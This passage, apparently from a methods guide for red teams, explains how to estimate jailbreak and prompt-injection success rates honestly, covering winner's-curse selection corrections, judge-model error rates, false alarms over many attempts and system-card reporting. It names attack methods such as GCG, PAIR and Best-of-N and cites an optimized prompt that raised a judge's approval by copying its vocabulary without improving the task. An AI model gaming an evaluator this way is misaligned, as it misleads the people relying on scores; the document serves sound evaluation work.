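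A claim that a particular prompt works x% of the time needs a re-test whenever one is possible. Even if the Beta(1,9) prior is exactly right, the estimate for the winner is only as precise as 15 draws, five real ones and ten from the prior. A re-test of 100 draws is much more precise and doesn't depend on the prior. A re-test is also necessary if the log leaves out failed attempts, if there are only a few independent candidates, or if the winner is a new kind of attack, because the other candidates may then be the wrong group to shrink its score toward.

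If the team can run only a few new attempts, it can use the shrunk distribution as the prior for a small re-test. Suppose an agent attack scored 4 out of 5, and two of ten new attempts succeed. The re-test alone gives 20%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 51%. Adding the ten attempts to the shrunk distribution, Beta(5,10), gives Beta(7,18), with a mean of 28% and a range of about 13% to 47%. This range is somewhat narrower, but it is valid only if the prior is right, so the team should publish the re-test result of two successes in ten attempts next to it.

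## Correcting for the fact of selection

A log that holds only the attacks that passed some cutoff is a poor basis for shrinkage, but a team that knows the exact cutoff can still correct each score separately, using *selective inference*. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, sum up the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." A selective estimate depends on how often a prompt of a given strength would get a certain score in the runs where it passes the cutoff, whereas an ordinary estimate considers all runs.

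In their simplest example, scientists measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose measurements are more than 1 away from zero. The usual test declares an effect when a measurement is more than 1.96 away from zero. If a quantity is really zero, the test wrongly declares an effect 5% of the time when the scientists test everything, but 16% of the time among the quantities they choose to test. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings that error rate back to 5%. The calculation doesn't use the number of measurements the scientists ignored, so a red team can make a similar correction without knowing how many candidates failed.

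### A threshold of 10 out of 20

Suppose a team sends each candidate 20 times and keeps those with at least 10 successes. If a candidate's true rate is p, its chance of scoring x, given that it passed, is the ordinary binomial probability divided by the chance of passing:

P(x, given a pass) = C(20, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(20 − x) / P(at least 10 successes).

For a fixed x, this expression is called the *conditional likelihood* of p, and the corrected estimate is the p that makes it largest. To find that p, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. The slope of the binomial part is (x − 20p) / [p(1 − p)]. The slope of the logarithm of the passing probability is the same expression, with x replaced by the average score among passing runs. The two cancel when

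x = average score of a candidate with true rate p, counting only the runs in which it passes.

A candidate with a true rate of 55% averages 11 successes across all its runs but about 12 across the runs that pass, so the estimate for a score of 12 is about 55%. A candidate with a true rate of 42.5% averages 8.5 successes overall and 11 when it passes, so the estimate for a score of 11 is 42.5%. The estimate for a score of 10 is zero, because any true rate above zero gives an average passing score above 10.

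The team calculates the 95% intervals from the same probabilities, keeping every p for which the observed score isn't in the top or bottom 2.5% of passing scores. The table compares these intervals with the ordinary exact binomial intervals.

| Successes in 20 draws | Plain estimate | Corrected estimate | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 27% to 73% | 0% to 71% |
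| 11 | 55% | 42.5% | 32% to 77% | 3% to 77% |
| 12 | 60% | 55% | 36% to 81% | 17% to 81% |
| 13 | 65% | 63% | 41% to 85% | 30% to 85% |
| 15 | 75% | 75% | 51% to 91% | 48% to 91% |

The correction has almost no effect on candidates that score a few successes above the threshold, because a candidate that typically scores 15 would have passed anyway. For candidates just above the threshold, the correction lowers the bottom of the interval a lot but barely changes the top.

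### Why a narrow pass is weak evidence

A weak candidate seldom reaches 10 successes, but when it does, it usually gets exactly 10. Among passing runs, a candidate with a 10% success rate scores exactly 10 about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a 30% rate and 30% for a 50% rate. Once the team conditions on the pass, it should therefore expect a score of 10 from a weak candidate.

The estimate of zero can't be right, because a prompt that never works can't score 10. Even a prompt with a 10% success rate would pass only about seven times in a million. Conditioning deliberately ignores how unlikely the pass was. Fithian and colleagues describe it as looking at the data in two stages, where the analyst first learns only that the candidate passed and then learns its exact score. Only the second stage counts as evidence. This makes the method valid for a candidate from any pool, but it discards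 useful information if the team knows something about the pool. With the Beta(1,9) prior, shrinkage would estimate the success rate of a candidate with 10 successes in 20 draws as 11/30, or 37%.

The corrected estimate is also too low on average, as the following exact calculations for candidates that pass show.

| True rate | Average plain estimate | Average corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 10% |
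| 40% | 54% | 26% |
| 50% | 57% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% | 52% |

For true rates of 50% and 60%, the plain estimate is closer on average than the corrected one. This matches the overcorrection that Forde and colleagues found in genetic data.

The intervals are more useful than the single number. Ordinary intervals fail badly for weak candidates. If a candidate with a true rate of 20% passes, its ordinary interval always excludes 20%, because even the interval for the lowest passing score, 10, starts at 27%. The corrected interval contains 20% for scores of 10, 11 and 12, which make up more than 99% of the candidate's passing scores. Van Zwet and Cator prove a general version of the ordinary interval's failure for normally distributed estimates. If a study has at most a 50% chance of reaching significance, then among significant results the ordinary 95% interval contains the true effect less than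 95% of the time.

### The same correction in genetics

Geneticists developed these corrections because they, too, publish mainly the effects that pass a threshold. Zöllner and Pritchard (2007), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated how common a genetic variant is and how much it raises the risk of disease, given that the study had detected it. According to Forde and colleagues, this method greatly reduced the bias even in small studies, though its estimates were slightly too low.

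The corrected estimates varied widely between datasets. Xu, Craiu and Sun cite a simulation in which Zöllner and Pritchard used them to plan replication studies. The right sample size was 1,261, but the calculated sizes ranged from about 500 to 100,000. A red team planning a re-test around a narrow pass would have the same difficulty, since a corrected interval of 3% to 77% is little help in choosing the number of draws.

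Two papers in 2008 made the method simpler. Ghosh, Zou and Wright showed in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008) that a researcher needs only the published effect and its standard error, so it is possible to correct old studies without their original data. They treat the effect, measured in standard errors, as a draw z from a normal distribution around the true value μ. If the study reports only effects beyond c in either direction, the conditional likelihood is

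φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The numerator measures how well μ predicts z, and the denominator is the chance of passing.

Ghosh and colleagues also considered two alternatives to the peak of this curve. The first is the curve's average, which treats the curve as a probability distribution for μ. The second is the midpoint between the peak and the average. The average is less extreme just above the threshold. In the red-team example, for a score of 10, the peak gives zero, the average gives about 24%, and the midpoint is 12%.

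Zhong and Prentice's *Bias reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios* covers two-stage studies. Their best estimator was nearly unbiased except when the study had very little chance of detecting the effect. In that case, all their corrected estimates also tended to vary more than the uncorrected one.

A red team with only 20 draws should use the binomial formula rather than the normal one. Fithian and colleagues warn that a normal approximation can be good for the whole distribution and still be poor beyond a high threshold, and only the part beyond the threshold matters here.

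### Combining the search with a re-test

The selected data alone can't give an unbiased estimate. Adding a re-test makes one possible, and that estimate can also make some use of the search draws.

Suppose a candidate scored 12 out of 20 in the search and 9 out of 20 in a re-test. Simple pooling gives 21/40, or 52.5%, which is biased upward. The re-test alone gives 45%, which is unbiased but ignores half of the data. The better estimate starts from the total of 21 successes. Given the total, the chance of each possible split between search and re-test doesn't depend on the true rate. The team can therefore average the re-test result over all the splits that could have occurred, leaving out those in which the candidate would have failed the search. With n search draws, m re-test draws, s successes in total and a threshold of c, the estimate is

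sum of [(s − k)/m × C(n, k) × C(m, s − k)] / sum of [C(n, k) × C(m, s − k)],

where both sums run over the search scores k from c to n. In the example, the average number of re-test successes over the allowed splits is 9.78, so the estimate is 9.78/20, or 49%. It remains unbiased because averaging an unbiased estimate in this way removes noise without shifting its mean.

Cohen and Sackrowitz used the same idea in 1989 to estimate the mean of whichever group ranked first, by conditioning on the groups' observed ranking. In *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, Bowden and Dudbridge (2009) adapted it to genetics, where researchers select variants by both rank and a significance threshold. Their estimate combines the first study with its replication and is more precise than the replication alone.

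The combined estimate also changes less if the researcher states the threshold wrongly. In the red-team example, if the true threshold was 11 rather than 10, the estimate from the search score alone falls from 55% to 47.5%, while the combined estimate falls only from 49% to 46%. This is because most of the information in the combined estimate comes from the re-test, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

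Fithian and colleagues extended the principle to tests and confidence intervals, and called the method *data carving*. For each possible true rate, the team calculates how the total number of successes would vary among candidates that passed the search, and keeps the rates for which the observed total isn't extreme. For 12 successes in the search and 9 in the re-test, this gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 67%. The exact interval from the re-test alone is 23% to 68%, so carving shortens the interval by about a seventh.

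### How much precision the search draws add

The gain depends on how much information remains in the search score once the team has discounted the pass. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which describes how sharply data distinguish between nearby values of the true rate. For the threshold of 10 out of 20, it can be expressed as a number of fresh draws:

| True rate | What the 20 search draws are worth after a pass |
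|---|---|
| 20% | 2 fresh draws |
| 40% | 5 fresh draws |
| 50% | 8 fresh draws |
| 60% | 13 fresh draws |
| 70% | 18 fresh draws |

If the true rate is 60% and the re-test has 20 draws, the combined data are equivalent to 33 draws, which could reduce the standard error by up to 22%. If the true rate is 40% and the re-test has 100 draws, the reduction is at most about 2%. The formula is therefore useful mainly for long agent tasks, where new attempts are expensive.

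The gains can be larger in other fields. Fithian and colleagues show that with two equal samples and an effect that was almost certain to pass, an interval from the second sample alone is about 41% longer than necessary. They also simulated a search for 7 real effects among 200 variables, with 100 observations. When they used 75 observations to choose the variables and the other 25 to test them, the tests detected real effects 47% of the time. Carving raised this to 97%. (Both figures count only the runs in which the first stage had picked out all seven.)

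### When the team keeps the top scorer

A team that keeps only its best candidate has no fixed threshold, but it can use the runner-up's score as one. If the other candidates' scores are independent of the winner's, the team can treat them as fixed, and the winner had to beat the highest of them to be selected.

Suppose the winning candidate succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the runner-up succeeds in 11, and the software gives ties to the candidate it tested first. If the winner was tested first, 11 successes would have been enough to win, and the corrected estimate is 47.5%. If the runner-up was tested first, the winner needed 12, and the estimate is zero. The estimate therefore depends on a tie-breaking rule that the team probably never thought about. If the runner-up had succeeded only 5 times, the estimate would be very close to 60% whichever candidate was tested first.

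Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed this approach for normally distributed scores in *Inference on Winners*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that, given which option won, their estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but that the interval can be infinitely long when the leading options are close. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that the standard version of such intervals has infinite average length. A success rate can't fall below zero, so a red team would instead get an interval like 0% to 71%.

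To prevent this, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method. They construct wide intervals that should contain the true success rates of all the prompts at once, then apply the conditional correction within those limits. The hybrid interval can't become much wider than the initial interval, but its guarantee is weaker. A conditional 95% interval contains the winner's true rate in 95% of the searches that a particular prompt wins, while the hybrid interval does so in 95% of all searches and could be wrong more often for some winning prompts than for others.

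*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) illustrates the difference with a clinical trial. Researchers who single out drug A because it won, and then claim that it works, need the conditional guarantee. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a claim about whichever treatment won, such as whether the winner's effect has changed. Similarly, a red team needs the conditional guarantee if it publishes a rate for one named prompt, but the weaker guarantee is enough if it reports on the best prompt its searches return.

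### Bounds for every candidate at once

A cruder method is to widen every candidate's interval until all of them are probably right at once. The interval is then valid for whichever candidate the team picks, whatever the reason. The usual way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, each interval has an error rate of 0.025%. A winner with 12 successes in 20 draws then has an interval of about 20% to 92%, compared with an ordinary 95% interval of 36% to 81%.

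Bonferroni intervals remain valid when the candidates are near-copies with correlated scores. They are wider than necessary in that case because the effective number of candidates is smaller than the pool, but the team doesn't have to estimate that number. They are also wider than necessary when most candidates have little chance of being selected. If 195 of 200 prompts almost never work, only the other five are likely to be selected, but the correction still counts all 200.

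Zrnic and Fithian's *zoom correction* divides the 5% mainly among the serious contenders. Let S(r) be the chance that one score misses its true rate by more than r, and let a candidate's gap be the distance between its score and the winner's. In the simple version of the method, the interval extends below the winner's score by the r that solves

sum over all candidates of S(the larger of r and (gap − r)/3) = 5%.

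A candidate close to the winner adds S(r) to the sum, as it would under Bonferroni, but one far behind adds almost nothing. This leaves more of the 5% for the other candidates and makes r smaller.

Suppose a team sends each of 200 prompts 400 times, so each score has a standard error of at most 2.5 points. Five prompts succeed about half the time, and the other 195 score at least 42 points lower than the winner. The lower limit of the winner's confidence interval is 9.2 points below its score with the Bonferroni correction, 6.4 points below with the zoom correction, and 4.9 points below with no correction.

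The method does not help when each candidate has few draws. Its lower limit improves on Bonferroni's only if some candidate is behind the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. For 200 candidates with 20 draws each, that margin is about 41 percentage points, so a candidate would have to be more than 164 points behind, which is impossible because success rates can differ by at most 100 points. Using the largest possible standard error, each candidate needs at least 54 draws for any improvement to be possible.

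Zrnic and Fithian tested the zoom correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two anonymous language models. They wanted a set of models that would include the truly best one with 90% confidence. When they scored models by the share of comparisons won, the Bonferroni correction left nine models in the set and the zoom correction left six. When they used a statistical rating of strength instead, Bonferroni left two and the zoom correction left one. They couldn't easily use conditional or hybrid methods, because each comparison affects two models' scores in ways that are hard to describe.

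Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method the most precise in most cases where scores are roughly normal and their correlations are known. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) also found that the hybrid method gave shorter intervals than an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian in every simulated setting. They suggest that using zoom intervals as the hybrid's first step would do better than either, especially when many candidates in the pool are clearly inferior.

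### When the attacker writes its own prompts

Conditional methods require the team to know which other results would have led it to report the same prompt. The team can easily work this out for a fixed list of prompts and a fixed threshold, but doing so is practically impossible when an attacker model reads the target model's replies and composes the next prompt in free text. If one reply had been worded differently, the attacker model might never have written the prompt that the team reported. To specify the selection rule, the team would therefore need to know how the attacker model would behave in every possible conversation.

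When no formula is available, Fithian and colleagues suggest simulation. The analyst assumes a true rate, generates artificial data many times, and keeps the runs that lead to the same selection. For a free-text search, the analyst would have to repeat the whole search and keep only the runs that produced the same winning prompt word for word, and almost none would.

*Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) presents a method for cases where the selection rule is hard to describe mathematically. The method still has to learn the distribution of the data given what the analyst selected. If a prompt would hardly ever appear in a second search, there is presumably too little data to learn that distribution from.

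Conditioning can still work in an adaptive search if simple software, rather than the attacker model, decides which prompts to keep. Once the attacker model has written a prompt, earlier replies don't affect that prompt's draws. If the software always makes 20 draws per prompt and the team reports every prompt with at least 10 successes, the formula for the threshold applies to each reported prompt, whoever wrote it. The threshold may even change during the search, for example because a prompt has to beat the current best score, as long as the software sets it before that prompt's first draw and logs it.

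The correction no longer applies if the attacker model abandons some prompts partway through because the replies look unpromising, or if the team reports only the prompt that survives to the end. The surviving prompt needs a re-test because it was kept partly for beating later rewrites, which the attacker model wrote after reading the replies to it.

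## Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The corrections described so far all assume the judge's verdicts are correct. Re-testing with the same judge removes its random errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

A search for strong attack prompts picks out prompts that got lucky and prompts whose replies the judge mislabels as harmful. Suppose 196 of 200 candidates succeed on 10% of draws, and the judge labels their replies correctly. The other four never succeed, but on 60% of draws they produce a harmless reply that the judge always labels harmful. If the team tries each candidate five times and keeps the top scorer, it will pick one of these four in about nine searches out of ten. That prompt will score about 60% again on 100 fresh draws, and the team will think it has confirmed a strong attack.

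*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from outside red teaming. A revised prompt for a system that finds defects copied the judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of the system's explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system became no more precise at finding defects.

Querying the same judge repeatedly doesn't correct its consistent mistakes. A judge model running at a temperature above zero can change its verdict on an unchanged reply, so Monteuuis and colleagues query it several times and require a harmful verdict every time. A borderline reply that the judge flags 30% of the time would be flagged in all five of five queries only 0.2% of the time. They conclude that any reply that passes this test is harmful, but that goes too far, because a reply that the judge always wrongly flags would also pass.

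### From the judged rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The judged success rate for single draws is then, on average,

judged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate. Subtracting FPR and dividing gives

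true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it for epidemiologists, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to judge models.

If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a judged success rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. The same judge would underrate an attack with a true rate of 80%, scoring it at 73%. Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes direction where the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one third for this judge. Most attacks on well-defended models have true rates below that point, so the judge's errors usually make them look stronger than they are.

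Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide data for trying this out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* They ran GCG on two Llama models with 520 harmful requests each, and one of the researchers labeled all 1,040 replies by hand. Of these, 48 were harmful, a true rate of 4.6%. The table shows how four automatic judges did on the same replies.

| Judge | Harmful replies flagged (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Judged rate |
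|---|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation gave the judged rate closest to 4.6%, yet it caught barely a quarter of the harmful replies. Its misses and false alarms happened to cancel out, so a plausible overall rate is poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

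The judge's errors also differed between the two target models, which can make the corrected rates badly wrong. OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% of the replies from Llama 2 and 7.7% of those from Llama 3. Over both models together, its TPR is 27% and its FPR 4.5%. Applying these pooled error rates to each model gives corrected rates of −5% for Llama 2 and 14% for Llama 3, while the rates based on human labels are 4.2% and 5.0%. To avoid such errors, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack. A team can reuse old error rates on a new model only if the judge has the same error rates on the old and new models, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance.

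A team has to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of human-labeled outputs, and this adds uncertainty. If J is the judged rate on n outputs, T the corrected rate, and the labeled sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs, the variance of T is approximately

[J(1 − J)/n + (1 − T)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + T² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

The corrected rate is unstable when the judge is hardly better than chance, because the divisor, TPR − FPR, is then close to zero. When the true rate is low, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the FPR. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

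In the example with a judged rate of 12%, suppose the team judged 1,000 outputs and measured the judge's error rates on 100 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 2.7 points. With 180 harmless and 20 harmful outputs, it would be 2.2 points for the same amount of reading. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labeling between harmless and harmful outputs.

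### False alarms over many attempts

A judge accurate enough for single attempts can be useless for ASR@N. Suppose a target model is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its outputs. The chance of at least one false alarm in N independent attempts at a goal is 1 − 0.995^N. That is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000, so the team would report an ASR@1000 of 99% for a safe model.

An FPR of 0.5% is lower than any in the table above, where the lowest is 6 in 992, or 0.6%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges from recent jailbreak research on two sets of human-labeled replies, and the lowest FPRs were 5.8% and 3.9%. At 3.9%, more than half of perfectly safe goals would count as successes within 18 attempts. The replies in that study were harder to judge than most, though, and one set left out refusals. A search against a robust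 model produces mostly plain refusals, which a decent judge rarely gets wrong.

False alarms also tend to cluster on certain goals, so the formula overestimates how many safe goals will produce one. Of the 34 harmless Llama 3 replies that OpenAI Moderation flagged, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If one goal in ten has an FPR of 5% and the rest have an FPR of zero, the average is still 0.5%, but only about 10% of safe goals produce a false alarm in 100 attempts.

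A team can correct ASR@N by using error rates for whole goals instead of single outputs. With independent errors and 100 attempts, the FPR for a goal is 39%. If the judge flags nearly every goal the attack achieves, a judged ASR@100 of 60% corresponds to a true rate of (0.60 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39), or about 34%. At 1,000 attempts, the divisor is less than 0.01, and the judged rate contains almost no information about the true one. To keep the FPR for a goal below 5% at 1,000 attempts, the judge could misread only about one harmless output in 20,000.

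More attempts don't make each flagged output more trustworthy either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this for programs that a model rewrites until one passes a set of tests. Resampling can't lower the chance that a program which passes is wrong. The share of flagged outputs that are really harmful, called the judge's *precision*, depends on how often the attack works:

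precision = TPR × true rate / judged rate.

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, 95% of the outputs it flags are real successes when the attack works on 10% of draws, but only 15% are when the attack works on 0.1%. Human review of flagged outputs is therefore most needed for models that are hard to break.

### An audit of flagged outputs

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured precision on a large scale. They used 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to attack four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The five attacks were resending the plain request, GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, PAIR (in which a second model refines the prompt) and Best-of-N. They ran the outputs through StrongREJECT, a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and kept those above 0.5.

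People then labeled 6,642 of these flagged outputs on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves and paid other people to label the remaining 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

Next, they tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. When judging Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time. Moving a judge's cutoff for calling an output harmful didn't help much. Among Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful one above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

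These results mostly describe hard cases, because Schwinn and colleagues kept only the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed nearly all the easy ones. Easy cases made up most of the GCG data of Wan and colleagues, where all eight judges they tested rejected the same 918 of the 1,040 replies. The labelers also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, and some judges apply a different standard. But red teams report flagged outputs as successes, so near-random accuracy on them is a serious problem.

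The paper's precision figures contradict each other. It gives the harmful outputs as "1437, 78%" and the harmless ones as "5205, 22%", but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper reports that outputs became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale, which suggests that the counts are right and only 22% of the flagged outputs were harmful.

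### Multiplying by precision

Schwinn and colleagues correct an attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. In their main illustration, Best-of-N has the highest ASR of the attacks before correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it has by far the most chances to trigger a false alarm.

The correction makes sense if the attack stops at the first flagged output, because precision is then roughly the chance that this output is harmful. But it doesn't give the attack's ASR@N. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of being harmful and flagged, and another 1% chance of being harmless and flagged. Precision is 50%, so an attack that stops at the first flag will reach a harmful output on half of the goals. An attacker who continued past the false alarms, up to 1,000 attempts, would reach one on almost all of them.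 Best-of-N's drop from first to last therefore shows that many of its reported successes were false, but not that it is the weakest attack when given all its attempts.

When a goal has several flagged outputs, multiplying the measured ASR by precision can give a very inaccurate estimate. If precision is 22% and the outputs are independent, the chance that at least one of m flagged outputs is harmful is 1 − 0.78^m, which is 71% for five outputs and 92% for ten. Suppose the judge flags ten outputs on each of 80 goals out of 100, and none on the rest. Multiplying by precision gives an ASR of 18%, while the formula for independent outputs gives 73%. The lower figure would be right if all ten outputs were harmful on some goals and none were on the others. Multiplying by precision can also overestimate ASR. If one goal has 100 harmful flagged outputs and nine goals have a single harmless one each,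 precision is 92%, but the attack succeeded on only one goal in ten.

Schwinn and colleagues plot how the chance of a real success rises with the number of flagged outputs, and they recommend collecting several flagged outputs per goal. However, their correction doesn't use the number of flagged outputs. To calculate the ASR correctly, a team has to record which goal each labeled output belongs to.

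Even for single draws, the correction doesn't account for harmful outputs that the judge missed. Multiplying the judged rate by precision gives the true rate times TPR, so the corrected rate is too low whenever the judge misses any harmful outputs. For the HarmBench classifier in the GCG data, the corrected rate is 2.6% instead of 4.6%. Schwinn and colleagues didn't label any unflagged outputs because nearly all would have been harmless, so their data can't be used to estimate how much the judge missed.

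According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that gives the definitive test only to patients with a positive first test will make the first test look better at finding disease than it is. Doctors call this verification bias. In some red-team data, the judge misses harmful replies more often than it flags harmless ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human labels on 200 replies and found 14 disagreements. In 13 of them, the judge had missed a harmful reply.

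### Same outputs, different judges

Reported success rates can change greatly when researchers change only the judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular program that runs known attacks on a model and reports a success rate for each type of attack. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and judged each reply twice, once with Garak's own checks, which mostly look for set phrases, and once with the language model Grok 4.1.

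The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported attack success rate can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. They also report that their method raises accuracy from 72% to 89%, with GPT-5.2 as the referee. These accuracy figures mostly measure agreement between language models, although the researchers checked the referee against some human labels.

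Nguyen and colleagues found that the attack that ranks best under one judge can rank worst under another. The table shows the share of goals that three of their eight attacks reached, averaged over three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
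| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read the 50 replies that their scoring model had picked for Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm. The comparison is imperfect because some attacks produced several replies per goal and the judging methods chose among them differently.

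Wan and colleagues had eight judges score the same replies, and GCG's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. Two of the judges disagreed about which Llama model was safer, though the human labels showed little difference between the models. The rate also depended on the cutoff. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

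Some of these apparent mistakes come from different definitions of harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as parody. Misinformation accounts for 23 of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses because the tool has no category for it. Researchers have to define harm before anyone can say which judge is wrong, and they often don't. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none.

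A majority vote among judges works only if they make different mistakes. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses a vote of seven judges, assuming that their individual biases average out. Those judges agreed weakly, with a score of about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often make the same mistakes. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

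### A second judge and human readers

Nguyen and colleagues advise using one judge to guide the search and another for the final score. The search finds prompts that exploit the first judge's mistakes, and a second judge with different weaknesses will reject many of them. In their own study, Qwen3 both wrote the persuasive prompts and served as the final judge, so some of the 52.7% score may reflect a bias toward its own style.

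The second judge should work differently from the first, since similar judges are likely to make the same mistakes. In Mu's comparison, the most accurate judge was JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the dataset from its own developers and 95.2% of the other, which came from the developers of a rival judge. As in any re-test, the team should commit to a judge beforehand.

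People should then read a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs. Suppose a judge flags 600 of 10,000 draws, and readers label 200 from each group. They find that 60% of the flagged sample and 1% of the unflagged sample are harmful. The estimated true rate is

0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 1% = 4.5%.

This estimate needs no separate TPR or FPR, and it applies to exactly the model and attack that the team tested. It is weakest in the unflagged group, where the 1% is based on two outputs. The 95% interval for that 1% runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, and that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to 7.0%. Medical research has the same problem, as described in the simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*.

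Readers can make better use of their time by concentrating on outputs that several judges disagree about. In the GCG data, the eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies, and these contained 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The team still needs a smaller random sample of the replies that every judge rejected, in case all the judges miss the same kind of harm. It also has to weight each group by its size.

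For ASR@N, the team should collect several flagged outputs per goal and have people read them before counting the goal as a success. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and the outputs are independent, people need to read about 12 to have a 95% chance of finding a real success. Requiring several flags without reading the outputs isn't enough. With an FPR of 0.5%, requiring three flags instead of one cuts false successes on safe goals from 39% to 1.4% at 100 attempts, but at 1,000 attempts 88% of safe goals would still be counted as successes.

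## Writing the result into a safety report

To correct a success rate in a safety report, or to tell whether someone already has, readers need to know how hard the team searched for attacks, how it chose what to publish, how often the attack worked afterward, and how often the judge was wrong. Developers have begun to publish some of this information.

### What developers publish

Anthropic gives one of the more detailed examples in its September 2026 system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. It reports five tests of prompt injection, and the table gives the results without the extra safeguards that look for injected instructions.

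| Test | Attempts per scenario | Where the attacks came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 and 15 | Public contests; Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked across many models | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | An automated attacker, Shade, trained on these scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | 200 | A stronger Shade, also trained on these scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios |
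| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Shade, tuned on these scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 10 | Attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios |

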